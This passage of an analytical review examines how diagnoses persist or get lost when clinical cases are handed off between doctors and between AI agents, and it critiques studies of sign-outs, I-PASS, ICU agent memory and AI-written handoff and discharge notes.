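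The experiment used 181 written cases that the model had diagnosed correctly when it could read the whole case. In the experiment, it started from a short description and could make six requests for information, one at a time. A word-matching program returned at most one fact per request, and the model gave a diagnosis after each request. Ling's appendix identifies the model as DeepSeek V3.2, although the main text names GPT-5.5.

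The model had also read each complete case, without the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful facts. Human reviewers checked 100 cases and agreed with its top choice 89% of the time. Ling's combined counts show that the outcome depended on what the request returned.

| What the request returned | Steps that began wrong | Still wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 300 | 300 (100%) |
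| A fact outside the top six | 171 | 166 (97%) |
| A fact ranked fourth to sixth | 68 | 58 (85%) |
| A fact ranked second or third | 53 | 33 (62%) |
| The top-ranked fact | 38 | 15 (39%) |

The 300 steps that returned nothing new gave no reason to change the diagnosis. The model kept a wrong diagnosis in 272 of the 330 steps that returned a new fact (82%), mostly after facts of little use. After the most useful fact, it corrected the diagnosis more often than not.

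A step also counted as "still wrong" if the model switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. For example, when a 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger, the model first suspected a skin infection and later an infected joint. He had torn a tendon when his finger caught in another player's jersey, but the model never obtained that fact.

The 91% also cannot be explained by the model holding on to its earlier diagnoses, because it never saw them. Each time it made a diagnosis, it received only the opening description and the facts gathered so far. OncoRounds is closer to a handoff because models could see their earlier work, but the difference in persistence between wrong and right diagnoses was modest.

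Ling's follow-up experiments suggest that earlier facts can interfere with diagnosis even when the model can't see an earlier diagnosis. In 114 cases where the model was wrong after three requests and had not found the top-ranked fact, Ling added that fact. In 53 of these cases, the model had diagnosed correctly from only the opening description and the top-ranked fact. When it also had the facts from its first three requests, it was right in only 18 of the 53. Repeat runs changed whether a diagnosis was correct only about 11% of the time, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

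The size of the effect is uncertain. Adding the top-ranked fact corrected 17% of the 114 cases, but in a later experiment that also added the fact after three requests, it corrected 47% of 95 cases.

The later experiment also tested whether wrong diagnoses become harder to correct as facts accumulate. In the 33 cases that Ling could follow throughout, the model corrected 48% of wrong diagnoses when it received the top-ranked fact after one request and 42% when it received it after twelve. That difference could easily be due to chance. In one case, the model attributed a man's two-month cough to his upper airways. When Ling added that the man had been hiking near Phoenix, the model correctly diagnosed Valley fever, a fungal infection, no matter how late the fact arrived.

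### An agent that inherits its own notes

An agent that follows a patient for days has to work from stored notes, so it does see its earlier conclusions. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on the records of 94 intensive-care stays. Senior physicians reviewed each stay from start to finish and judged 930 half-hour windows. For each window they recorded whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, which problems were acute, which actions would help within the hour and which would be dangerous. The agents saw only what had happened up to that point.

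The physicians judged with hindsight, so the researchers did not have to treat whatever the hospital did as correct. The physicians rated about 5% of the recorded actions as potentially harmful. But knowing how a stay ended may have made them harsher, as in Zwaan and colleagues' experiment.

Shen and colleagues built an agent called ICU-Evo, which keeps its notes in five parts:

1. Every half hour, a fixed program stores the latest raw measurements and updates the trends in vital signs and laboratory values.
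2. Every six hours, a language model summarizes the period and adds the summary to a running account of the stay. It also adds turning points, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, to a permanent log.
3. Also every six hours, the model proposes up to two hypotheses about how this patient differs from a typical one. It checks existing hypotheses against the log, listing events for and against each. The system accepts a hypothesis if it has more support than opposition.
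4. When the agent has to give advice, the model reads all five parts: recent measurements, trends, log, summaries and hypotheses.

Every six hours, the agent hands off to itself through notes that cite the events behind them. A clinician can use those citations to check a hypothesis against the record, which would not be possible with only the heading "acute heart failure."

Some of the instructions could nevertheless encourage diagnostic momentum. If the previous summary established a condition, the model must describe current findings as that condition continuing, escalating or resolving, not as something new. The model must also propose hypotheses about unusual responses to treatment, but a hypothesis cannot be a diagnosis. For the woman in bed 12, the agent might store "responds less than expected to diuretics". It would then count her continuing breathlessness as support for that hypothesis,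 although the breathlessness should cast doubt on the diagnosis.

Counting events for and against a hypothesis can also count one problem several times. In one patient's notes, four events supported the hypothesis that low oxygen was not responding to treatment, but all four were readings of oxygen levels or oxygen treatment. If a single scan had shown another cause, the count would still have favored that hypothesis four to one.

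Even so, the notes helped Gemini 3.1 Pro identify acute problems. It scored 0.823 with ICU-Evo, 0.732 with a running summary plus the current half hour, and 0.486 when it read the entire record up to that point. But ICU-Evo judged the patient's overall direction correctly in only 46% of windows, while always answering "stable" would have been correct in about 63%.

### Whether ICU-Evo was anchored

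Shen and colleagues conclude that agents commit too early to one interpretation and ignore later evidence. Their main numerical evidence comes from removing one part of the memory at a time. In the table, the action score measures how well the agent's top five recommendations matched the physicians' list. The harmful share is the proportion of recommendations that matched an action the physicians marked as dangerous.

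| Part removed | Qwen3-235B, action score | Qwen3-235B, harmful share | Gemini 3.1 Pro, action score | Gemini 3.1 Pro, harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.526 | 0.117 | 0.676 | 0.300 |
| Recent measurements | 0.447 | 0.117 | 0.507 | 0.087 |
| Trends | 0.559 | 0.122 | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| Event log | 0.595 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.099 |
| Summaries | 0.557 | 0.138 | 0.506 | 0.090 |
| Hypotheses | 0.601 | 0.141 | 0.555 | 0.088 |

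The researchers cite Qwen3, whose action score rose from 0.526 to 0.601 without the stored hypotheses. But the score rose almost as much without the event log, which contains no hypotheses, and also rose without the trends or the summaries. Qwen3 may just have done better with less text. Its harmful share increased slightly when the hypotheses were removed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were leading it to choose dangerous treatments. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be chance.

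The opposite appears to be true for Gemini, whose action score is lower without the hypotheses. Its harmful share also seems to fall by about two thirds whichever of the five parts is removed. Five different removals are unlikely to have the same large benefit, so the figures for the complete Gemini system are probably wrong.

Shen and colleagues also report results by disease for five groups that make up 77 of the 94 patients. In those groups, the complete Gemini system's share of harmful recommendations was between 0.089 and 0.120. For the overall share to be 0.300, more than 100% of the recommendations for the other 17 patients would have to be harmful. The system's overall action score is also inconsistent with its results by disease, and it is identical to GPT-5.4's.

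The complete Gemini system averages about 0.55 for actions and 0.10 for harmful advice across the 77 patients. Its scores without hypotheses are similar, so removing the hypotheses probably made little difference to Gemini.

The study's most alarming figure, that 47.3% of GPT-5.4's recommendations with ICU-Evo were potentially harmful, fails the same check. In the five disease groups, the share was between 10% and 18%. On a larger set of 11,862 windows labeled by a language model, it was 9.0%. That is still a lot of potentially harmful advice for an intensive-care unit, but no higher than the 9.6% for a simpler system that retrieved five earlier windows.

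The researchers' example of anchoring is also debatable. The patient had a long-standing heart defect that kept blood oxygen between 85% and 93%. ICU-Evo had stored the hypothesis about low oxygen described above, and on the fourth day it recommended continuing oxygen with a target of 88% to 92%. The scoring software matched this to an action on the physicians' list of dangerous ones, raising oxygen above 95%. The advice was not ideal, because the physicians wanted oxygen given only below 85% or if symptoms appeared. But its target was within the patient's normal range, and it warned against giving too much.

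Another of their cases is more convincing. A 55-year-old woman with bleeding around the brain had sudden rises in pressure inside the skull. ICU-Evo stored the expectation that she would need "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment with concentrated fluids that draw water out of the brain. By the eighth day her blood sodium had risen to 155, high enough to make more of that treatment dangerous, but the agent still recommended it. Its trend notes contained no sodium values to check the stored expectation against. But the treatment is also a standard response to high pressure in the skull, so the model might have recommended it without the stored expectation.

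Removing part of an agent's memory shows whether that part is useful on average, but not whether the agent keeps a wrong hypothesis after later results contradict it. To test that, researchers could randomly place a correct hypothesis, a plausible wrong one or none in the agent's notes, then supply identical later results. If agents given the wrong hypothesis take longer to reach the correct diagnosis than agents given none, the stored hypothesis is causing the delay.

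## What is lost or added when a case is passed on

A wrong hypothesis in an agent's notes does damage because each new set of notes repeats it. Other information gets left out. For example, if a patient's notes don't mention that she spent a week in bed and that her calf aches, the doctor covering the ward overnight would have little reason to suspect a clot, even after reading them carefully.

### What doctors leave out at the end of a shift

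Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008), in *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, studied sign-outs, the handoffs doctors make when a shift ends. They recorded 88 sessions among internal medicine trainees at Yale-New Haven Hospital in 2006, which included 503 sign-outs of individual patients. The next morning, they interviewed almost all the doctors who had taken over.

The median sign-out took 35 seconds. Half of the spoken sign-outs and 38% of the written ones described the patient's current condition. Where the researchers could combine the spoken and written versions, 114 of 298 sign-outs (38%) still lacked the patient's condition, the course of the hospital stay, or whether anything needed doing overnight. Several participants said the tape recorder had made them more thorough than usual, so ordinary sign-outs probably leave out more.

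Some omissions left the night doctor without a plan. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Sign-out inadequacies during transfers really do endanger patients* (2008) describes a patient from these recordings who had several seizures during her stay, but whose sign-out included no instructions for treating another one. In another case, the night doctor was told to stop an insulin drip but not which injections should replace it. When nobody was assigned to follow up on a test, an abnormal result could go unread.

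The researchers did not score whether doctors conveyed how sure they were of a diagnosis, but one case shows how doubt can get lost. A resident handing over a patient with alcoholism and a fast pulse told the night doctor to feel free to treat the patient's anxiety as withdrawal if it seemed more like that. The written sheet left out his drinking and recorded a sedative given for a panic attack, so it included only one of the two possible explanations. The patient went without treatment for several hours and deteriorated sharply that night.

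Losses also build up when a patient is handed off repeatedly. At this hospital, a day doctor often signed out to an on-call colleague, who signed out to the night doctor a few hours later. In 46 of 211 second sign-outs (22%), the on-call doctor omitted or misstated important information from the first. If every later handoff had the same 22% chance of such an error, fewer than half of cases would go through three of them without one.

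The sender may not notice the loss. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, asked first-year pediatric residents going off duty to predict what the doctor taking over would name as the important information. The residents overestimated how much they had communicated. More recently, *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* found gaps in hand-offs at another hospital and recommended particular attention to illness severity, contingency plans and having the recipient repeat back the main points.

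### How often harm follows

Nobody has a good figure for how often poor handoffs harm patients. *Patient perspectives on surgical handover quality* notes that the rate in surgery is unknown, although a third of residents report a recent safety event that resulted from a poor handoff.

Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, interviewed 26 first-year residents who had taken over 82 patients. The residents described 25 incidents that they attributed to a poor sign-out, often because it had left out a medication, an active problem or a pending test. In nearly all of them, the immediate result was that the doctor was unsure what to do. That can lead to repeated or unnecessary tests, which is a real harm but much less serious than a death. The researchers asked specifically about things that went wrong, so the interviews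 can't show how often similar omissions made no difference.

In *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026) compared the outcomes of patients who were and were not handed off between emergency physicians. They studied 21,136 visits to five emergency departments in Québec City that ended in admission, about half of which involved a handoff. In the raw figures, patients who were handed off died less often (7.8%, against 9.4%), probably because specialists saw the sickest patients before the shift ended.

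After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death was 11% higher with a handoff, but the 95% interval ran from 6% lower to 30% higher. At a death rate of about 8%, an 11% increase would mean nine more deaths per 1,000 patients, so the study does not rule out a serious effect. Adadja and colleagues warn against concluding that handoffs carry no risk.

The study may also have hidden some of the harm by adjusting for how long patients waited for a specialist and how long they spent in the department. If a muddled handoff delays the call to the specialist, patients harmed by that delay are compared with others who waited just as long for different reasons. Every patient also changed hands at least once, when the ward admitted them, so the study could only compare more handoffs with fewer. It would miss any error, like the one with the woman in bed 12, that the move to the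 ward causes in both groups.

### What malpractice figures can and cannot show

*Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022) found a communication failure in 49% of a random sample of claims from 2001 to 2011. Of those failures, 40% involved a handoff, or about one claim in five overall. The details most often miscommunicated were contingency plans, the diagnosis and the severity of the illness, which fits the Yale recordings.

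Newer figures come from Candello, a database run by the insurer CRICO. It covers a third of US malpractice claims, according to *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025). In *Financial Impact of Medical Miscommunication*, Tremont reports that communication failures contributed to 40% of Candello's cases over ten years, up from 31% in an earlier report. But 63% of the newer communication cases involved a breakdown between a clinician and a patient, which means many did not involve handoffs.

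The share depends heavily on who counts the cases. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety news roundup* gives Candello's earlier figure as 30%, for cases from 2009 to 2013. Researchers found 49% in their sample of CRICO's claims from 2001 to 2011, but two reviewers who read the same files from that sample agreed on only 81% of them.

Reports of serious events give even higher figures. *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery* cites communication failure as the main root cause of 65% of the events reported to the Joint Commission, a US accreditation body, in 2006. Hospitals choose which events to report, and the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) warns that its data cannot show how often such events actually happen.

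A more basic problem is that all of these shares start from the harm and look backward. To work out how much a communication failure raises the risk, one also needs to know how often communication fails for patients in general. If *s* is the share of harmed patients with a failure and *p* is the share of all patients with one, Bayes' rule gives:

risk with a failure ÷ risk without one = *s*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*(1 − *s*)

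With *s* fixed at 40%, the answer depends entirely on *p*.

| Share of all patients with a communication failure | Risk with a failure, relative to risk without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 |

In the Yale recordings, 38% of sign-outs lacked at least one basic element. If each of those counted as a communication failure, the ratio would be 1.1, and we would expect to find failures in about 40% of malpractice cases even if they did no harm. That ratio is probably too low, because claims reviewers look for failures that mattered, and many omissions at sign-out are trivial. But nobody has applied the reviewers' standard to patients who weren't harmed, so the true ratio is unknown.

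Two other factors raise the malpractice share. Patients who feel ignored are more likely to sue, as Tremont notes, so claims over-represent bad communication. Reviewers also know that the case ended badly, and knowing this makes people find more faults, as Zwaan and colleagues showed with diagnostic biases.

### The case for a fresh reader

A handoff can also prevent harm. The doctor taking over has not yet committed to the diagnosis and may notice that "CHF flare-up" doesn't explain a sore calf. But the new doctor has to examine the patient or question the story to notice this, and the Yale recordings contain little of either. Across 503 sign-outs, recipients made 28 suggestions and disagreed nine times, and in 59% of the sign-outs they asked no questions. Night doctors asked about half as many questions per patient as doctors taking over their own team's patients, partly because they saw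 themselves as just covering until morning.

Some of them may have caught errors later in the night, which the tapes would not have recorded. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients have a wrong diagnosis at handoff, and the new doctor corrects two of them, while lost information harms two other patients. The average outcome is then the same as with no handoff. A study like the one in Québec would find no effect, even though a better handoff could have prevented the two harms and kept the two corrections.

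Two large US trials changed the number of handoffs indirectly, by letting some trainee doctors work longer shifts so that patients changed hands less often. In 2015–2016, the iCOMPARE trial randomly assigned 63 internal medicine training programs to either standard rules or flexible ones with no limits on shift length. The 30-day death rate went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The trial was designed to show that flexible hours were no more than one percentage point worse, and the result narrowly met that standard, with an upper limit of 0.93 points.

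The FIRST trial did the same with 117 surgical programs and 138,691 patients. Death or serious complications followed 9.1% of operations under flexible rules and 9.0% under standard ones. The trial also has direct evidence that handoffs changed, as 32% of residents under flexible rules reported handing off active patient problems, compared with 46% under standard ones.

So cutting handoffs by extending shifts did not visibly help patients. Handoffs could still be harmful, because doctors on longer shifts are also more tired, and the harm from fatigue could have canceled out the benefit of continuity. Death rates are also a crude measure of communication, since both trials would count the woman in bed 12 as a success if she survived, even if the ward found her clot a day late.

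### Handoff notes written by AI

If hospitals can't do without handoffs, a language model might at least write more complete handoff notes. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which is now outdated, on 1,500 emergency visits to a New York hospital. Its context window was so short that another model first had to select the most relevant sentences from the chart, and anything that model skipped could not reach the note.

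Three emergency physicians rated the AI's notes and the physicians' notes for 50 patients and found incorrect content in 9.6% of the AI's notes and 2.0% of the physicians'. On a five-level safety scale, 8.7% of ratings placed the omissions in the AI's notes at the second-worst level, and 7.3% placed their faulty logic there. No rating placed omissions or faulty logic in the physicians' notes at that level. No note was rated at the worst level, life-threatening risk. Invented facts, the error people most associate with language models, were rare and posed little or no danger.

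The AI's notes ranked above the physicians' on automatic scores, however. On ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a note shares with a reference note, the AI's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' scored 0.088. The research team had edited the reference notes in the same way as the model's training examples, so the model had in effect learned to write like the reference. The physicians also used abbreviations and jargon, which lower such scores.

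The physicians' notes also contained information that was nowhere in the chart. An emergency physician handing over a patient might remember something about her calf that nobody recorded, but no model summarizing only the chart could include it.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) evaluated summaries that GPT-4 wrote in the I-PASS format for 50 patients at an urban academic hospital between February and April 2024. The emergency clinicians on shift rated the summaries and had safety concerns about three of them (6%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Six responses mentioned missing medications, laboratory results or other essentials, and eight disputed how the model had described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests.

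The study had no physician-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether 6% is better or worse than usual. Its raters were also the senders, so they knew the patients and could spot a missing drug that a ward doctor reading the same summary could not. But someone who already knows the case may find a summary clear even when it lacks detail.

A larger comparison used discharge summaries, which hand a patient's care over to doctors outside the hospital. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reviewed in July 2024 an AI summary and a physician summary for each of 100 hospital stays, without knowing which was which. The AI's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' 1.82, counting inaccuracies, omissions and inventions. The errors were equally harmful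 on average, but the AI's summaries had more of them, so their overall harm score was higher, at 0.84 against 0.36. Both scores were low on a scale that runs to 7.

The reviewers nevertheless rated the two kinds of summary about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference, though they found the AI's more concise and coherent. A ward or family doctor who has only the finished summary would be even less likely to notice what is missing.

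Later evidence from the Netherlands suggests that accuracy may be easier to fix than completeness. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated a tool built into a hospital's record system in April 2025. Eight blinded clinicians reviewed 292 pairs of summaries. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both clinicians reviewing a case trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

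The AI did better than physicians at a different task, writing one-line introductions such as "82-year-old woman with heart failure, short of breath" for emergency patients. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians at UCSF rated the AI's introductions to 99 patients higher than physicians' for both accuracy and completeness.

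The table shows the four comparisons. Scores run from 1 to 5 and are averages, except the Dutch scores, which are medians.

| Type of note | Completeness, AI | Completeness, physicians | Accuracy, AI | Accuracy, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-to-ward handoffs, New York | 4.00 | 4.16 | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Discharge summaries, San Francisco | 3.72 | 4.13 | 2.91 errors | 1.82 errors |
| Discharge summaries, Netherlands | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
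| One-line introductions, San Francisco | 3.69 | 3.25 | 4.18 | 3.40 |

The most likely reason for the exception is that a one-line introduction draws mostly on the patient's history, and the model could read notes from several earlier visits that a busy physician might only skim. A handoff depends more on what happened in the last few hours, some of which only the physician knows. A one-line introduction can also mislead in a way those ratings don't measure. For the woman in bed 12, an accurate and complete line based on old notes would open with her heart failure, the label that misled everyone.

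The handoff and discharge studies all ran their models between late 2023 and April 2025. Current models probably leave out less of what is in the chart, but these studies can't show how much less.

### When one model reads another's notes

Once AI writes part of the record, other AI systems will read it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested what happens to a diagnosis that one model adds without good reason. In the paper's example, a doctor notes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back, but mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. A model might turn that remark into a diagnosis under active consideration.

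The experiment used 300 hospital stays from an older US database that predates language models, so all the AI text in it came from the researchers. It had four steps:

1. The researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record. Some were related to the patient's main illness, meaning that the two often occur together, and others were not.
2. A model called Qwen3.8-27B reworded one passage of the notes without changing its meaning. This gave the control record.
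3. The same model then added the chosen diagnosis to that passage as a possibility, neither confirmed nor ruled out.
4. A second model, the reader, wrote the hospital-course section of a discharge summary from each version. The added diagnosis counted as carried over if it appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

The main reader, Gemma-4-26B, carried over 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. All six were open-weight models, so the researchers could run them on their own machines, as the database's rules required. Nobody has run this test on the leading commercial models.

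Readers stated an added diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases, which is evidence against diagnostic momentum, at least over a single step. However, the prompt told them to leave every "possible" and "cannot be excluded" unchanged. Without that instruction, they might have stated more of the diagnoses as confirmed.

Whether the readers made a mistake is also debatable, since they were told to summarize the notes faithfully and the notes listed the diagnosis as possible. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records carried over the most added diagnoses, and the one with the lowest rating carried over the fewest. A careful summarizer may pass on more of what it reads, including errors.

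It would be worse for a reader to drop every tentative diagnosis. If the triage nurse had written "possible embolism" about the woman in bed 12, the patient's safety would have depended on each later summary keeping those two words. In this experiment, the main reader left out about three quarters of the related possibilities. A possibility backed by other findings in the chart would presumably be kept more often, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

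A physician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported and that most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had carried over, and the physician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had picked half of the 24 pairs because the diagnosis carried over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses carry over. The review also shows that the 24.6% includes some diagnoses a doctor might have welcomed.

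An added diagnosis can also spread more than once, because the original note stays in the chart and every new summary might pick it up. If five summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 76%. The true figure is probably lower, since readers are likely to pick up and skip the same diagnoses. But once the diagnosis is in two notes, the next reader may count it twice. Liu and colleagues tested only one round and say that repeated rounds still need study.

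### Why the quality scores missed it

Liu and colleagues also scored each summary as a whole. They measured how closely the summary's wording matched the one the patient's own doctors had written, and had a language model rate its accuracy, coverage and overall usability from 1 to 5. Adding the diagnosis made a statistically significant difference in only two of 70 comparisons, fewer than the three or four expected by chance alone.

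One reason is that a few words about a possible diagnosis barely change how closely a long summary matches another. Another is that averaging hides a loss that affects only some summaries. Suppose that each summary with an added diagnosis loses half a point for accuracy, a clear drop. Only about a quarter of the main reader's summaries had one, so the average would fall by only 0.12. The researchers measured the same drop for related diagnoses, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.02. That drop may be due to chance, but a real loss of half a point per affected summary would produce the same average. To find this kind of error, a hospital would have to check individual diagnoses against the record, as the researchers' second evaluation did.

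The scores did reflect a more diffuse problem in a separate experiment, where Liu and colleagues left the diagnoses unchanged and inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the record. When these made up half the text, the accuracy rating of the main reader's summaries was 0.47 points lower than with the same amount of copied human text. Rewording the copied text with AI had almost no effect, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. With more AI summaries in the record, the reader wrote longer summaries and included more statements that the patient's doctors had left out. Few of those statements contradicted the doctors' version, so many may have been true but unimportant.

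Qwen3.8-27B lost about as much when it read its own summaries, so an agent that relies on its earlier notes can't count on understanding them better than another model's.

Summaries passed between AI agents can also keep a fact but drop the condition attached to it, as Wang, Goyal and colleagues found in *Facts Without Rules* (2026).

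## Structured handoffs and which parts work for AI

Many hospitals try to prevent these losses by giving every handoff the same structure. I-PASS, which the pediatrician Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed, is one of the most widely used formats for doctors changing shifts. Its name stands for five elements, each targeting a different failure.

| Element | What it contains | Failure it should prevent |
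|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | The new doctor, who has many unfamiliar patients, gets to the sickest one too late |
| Patient summary | A summary statement, the events before admission, the hospital course, the current assessment and the plan | The new doctor lacks the facts needed to question the diagnosis |
| Action list | Tasks still to do, or a statement that there are none | Nobody follows up a test or gives a treatment |
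| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do if it does | The patient gets worse and the new doctor has to improvise |
| Synthesis by receiver | The new doctor restates the main points and asks questions | The new doctor mishears something or keeps a doubt quiet |

The parts of the patient summary come from *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. The original handoff about the woman in bed 12 (a heart failure flare-up, diuretic given, waiting for a ward bed) was a short patient summary with none of the other four I-PASS elements.

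### The nine-hospital study

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a 23% fall in medical errors, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, after Starmer's team introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors at nine pediatric programs in the United States and Canada. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Research nurses searched for errors in 10,740 admissions, about half before the change and half after. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

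The study had no control group, so a general improvement in care could explain some of the fall. To limit this problem, the researchers staggered the hospitals' start dates and compared the same six months of the year before and after. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed (3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after), which suggests that the nurses weren't just finding fewer incidents of every kind in the second period. The nurses knew whether the program had started. The two physicians who judged each incident did not, but they could not correct for incidents the nurses had missed.

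Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the other three, the error rate per 100 admissions went from 20.8 to 16.6, from 19.0 to 20.2 and from 22.1 to 26.0. Doctors at all nine included illness severity, contingency plans and a readback by the receiver more often than before, so including these elements more often did not guarantee fewer errors.

The average also depends heavily on two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, over twice the rate of any other. If every hospital had kept its original error rate, the nine together would have had about 1,260 errors in the second period instead of 981. Those two hospitals account for two thirds of the difference. Errors at the other seven fell by about 12%. Hospitals that have had an unusually bad six months tend to improve afterward even without a program.

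Medication errors made up about half of all errors before the program, and their rate hardly changed. Diagnostic errors, the kind that matters most for the woman in bed 12, fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions. Errors in taking a history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero. Better handoffs are unlikely to have eliminated them completely, so part of that drop may come from how the reviewers classified incidents.

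The hospitals also introduced the five headings as part of a wider program. Trainees attended a two-hour workshop, did an hour of role-play and completed a computer module. Senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback, and posters promoted the program. The study can't separate the effects of the format and the training, or show which of the five elements mattered. A hospital that gave an AI agent the five headings would be copying only one part of what the study tested.

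### Later results

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes extending the program to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals and many adult wards. Major harm from poor handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per trainee per year, and minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3, both drops of 47%.

These figures are less reliable than the 2014 ones because they come from surveys of the trainees. After months of training and posters about better handoffs, trainees had to decide whether a handoff had caused the harm. Only 58.6% of the surveys came back. The starting rate comes from 245 surveys, each covering two to four weeks, which implies only about 16 to 32 major harms. In the community hospitals alone, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Several of the researchers own shares in a company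 that sells I-PASS training, although statisticians with no connection to the company analyzed the data.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months after the intervention. Readmissions, urinary infections and pulmonary embolisms did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides handoffs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit to patients.

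Doctors also find it hard to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this its most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, researchers still need to examine whether more experienced physicians keep using I-PASS.

An AI system could easily fill in all five headings every time, but a complete form can still be wrong. In the nine-hospital study, a statement that the sender expected no problems counted as a contingency plan. A handoff that read "Acute heart failure, nothing to do, no problems expected" would therefore have earned credit for two elements and given the ward team no reason to look for a clot.

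### Human limits and missing information

Harvard Medical School notes that doctors finishing a shift may be tired and rushed and leave out important facts. An AI receiver doesn't get tired, but it can't read what the doctor left out. How useful each I-PASS element is to an AI receiver depends on whether it compensates for a human limit or supplies information the receiver can't get elsewhere.

The action list is mainly a memory aid. An agent connected to the hospital's orders and results could rebuild most of the list and would be less likely than a busy doctor to forget a task after an interruption. But it would miss anything only the sender knew, such as a promise to call the patient's daughter. It would also need to know which tasks it was now responsible for.

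An illness severity rating helps a doctor divide limited attention among patients. An agent that could review every patient every few minutes would have less need for a ranking. But the rating can also convey a bedside impression that may not appear in any vital sign. To pass that impression on, the sender has to write down what they saw, because "stable" without a reason is another early label.

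An AI receiver needs the patient summary and the contingency plans as much as a doctor does. It could not learn from the chart that the woman in bed 12 had spent a week in bed, or what the emergency physician planned to do if the diuretic failed. It might use contingency plans more consistently than a doctor would, since software can compare every new result with a written threshold.

The receiver's synthesis, in which the receiver restates the handoff and asks questions, addresses two human problems, mishearing and reluctance to ask. A model has the exact text, so it has little need to repeat it. Embarrassment doesn't keep a model from asking questions either, but in Handler and colleagues' tests, models usually answered low-risk health questions without asking for missing details. For an AI receiver, asking questions is therefore more useful than restating the handoff.

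### Why a fluent repetition proves little

In the 32-hospital study, observers rated the receiver's synthesis very good or excellent in 31% of handoffs at the start and 83% at the end. They judged how well the trainee restated the case, not the trainee's decisions later that night. In people, the two are probably related, because someone who has not followed a case will often restate it incorrectly. But a language model can rephrase text in its context window even if the facts won't affect its next decision.

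Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of doctors receiving a case have understood it. Those who understood it restate it correctly 95% of the time, and those who did not understand it still restate it correctly 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a correct restatement raises the probability that a doctor understood the case from 70% to about 82%. Now suppose a model also has a 70% chance of using the facts it receives, and restates the case correctly 99% of the time when it will use them and 97% of the time when it won't. A correct restatement then leaves the probability that it will use them at about 70%.

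Models can also report a fact without acting on it, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did with the warning signs in Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations. A readback checks only whether the message was received correctly, so both doctors could agree that the message about bed 12 was "acute heart failure" even though that diagnosis was wrong.

A stronger check is to change a fact and see whether the plan changes. A hospital could give an agent two versions of the handoff, one with the week in bed and the sore calf and one without. If the agent recommended the same tests both times, it would be repeating those facts without giving them enough weight. A supervising doctor could also ask about something not covered in the summary, such as which result would make heart failure less likely.

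### Reconciling the record with the sender's account

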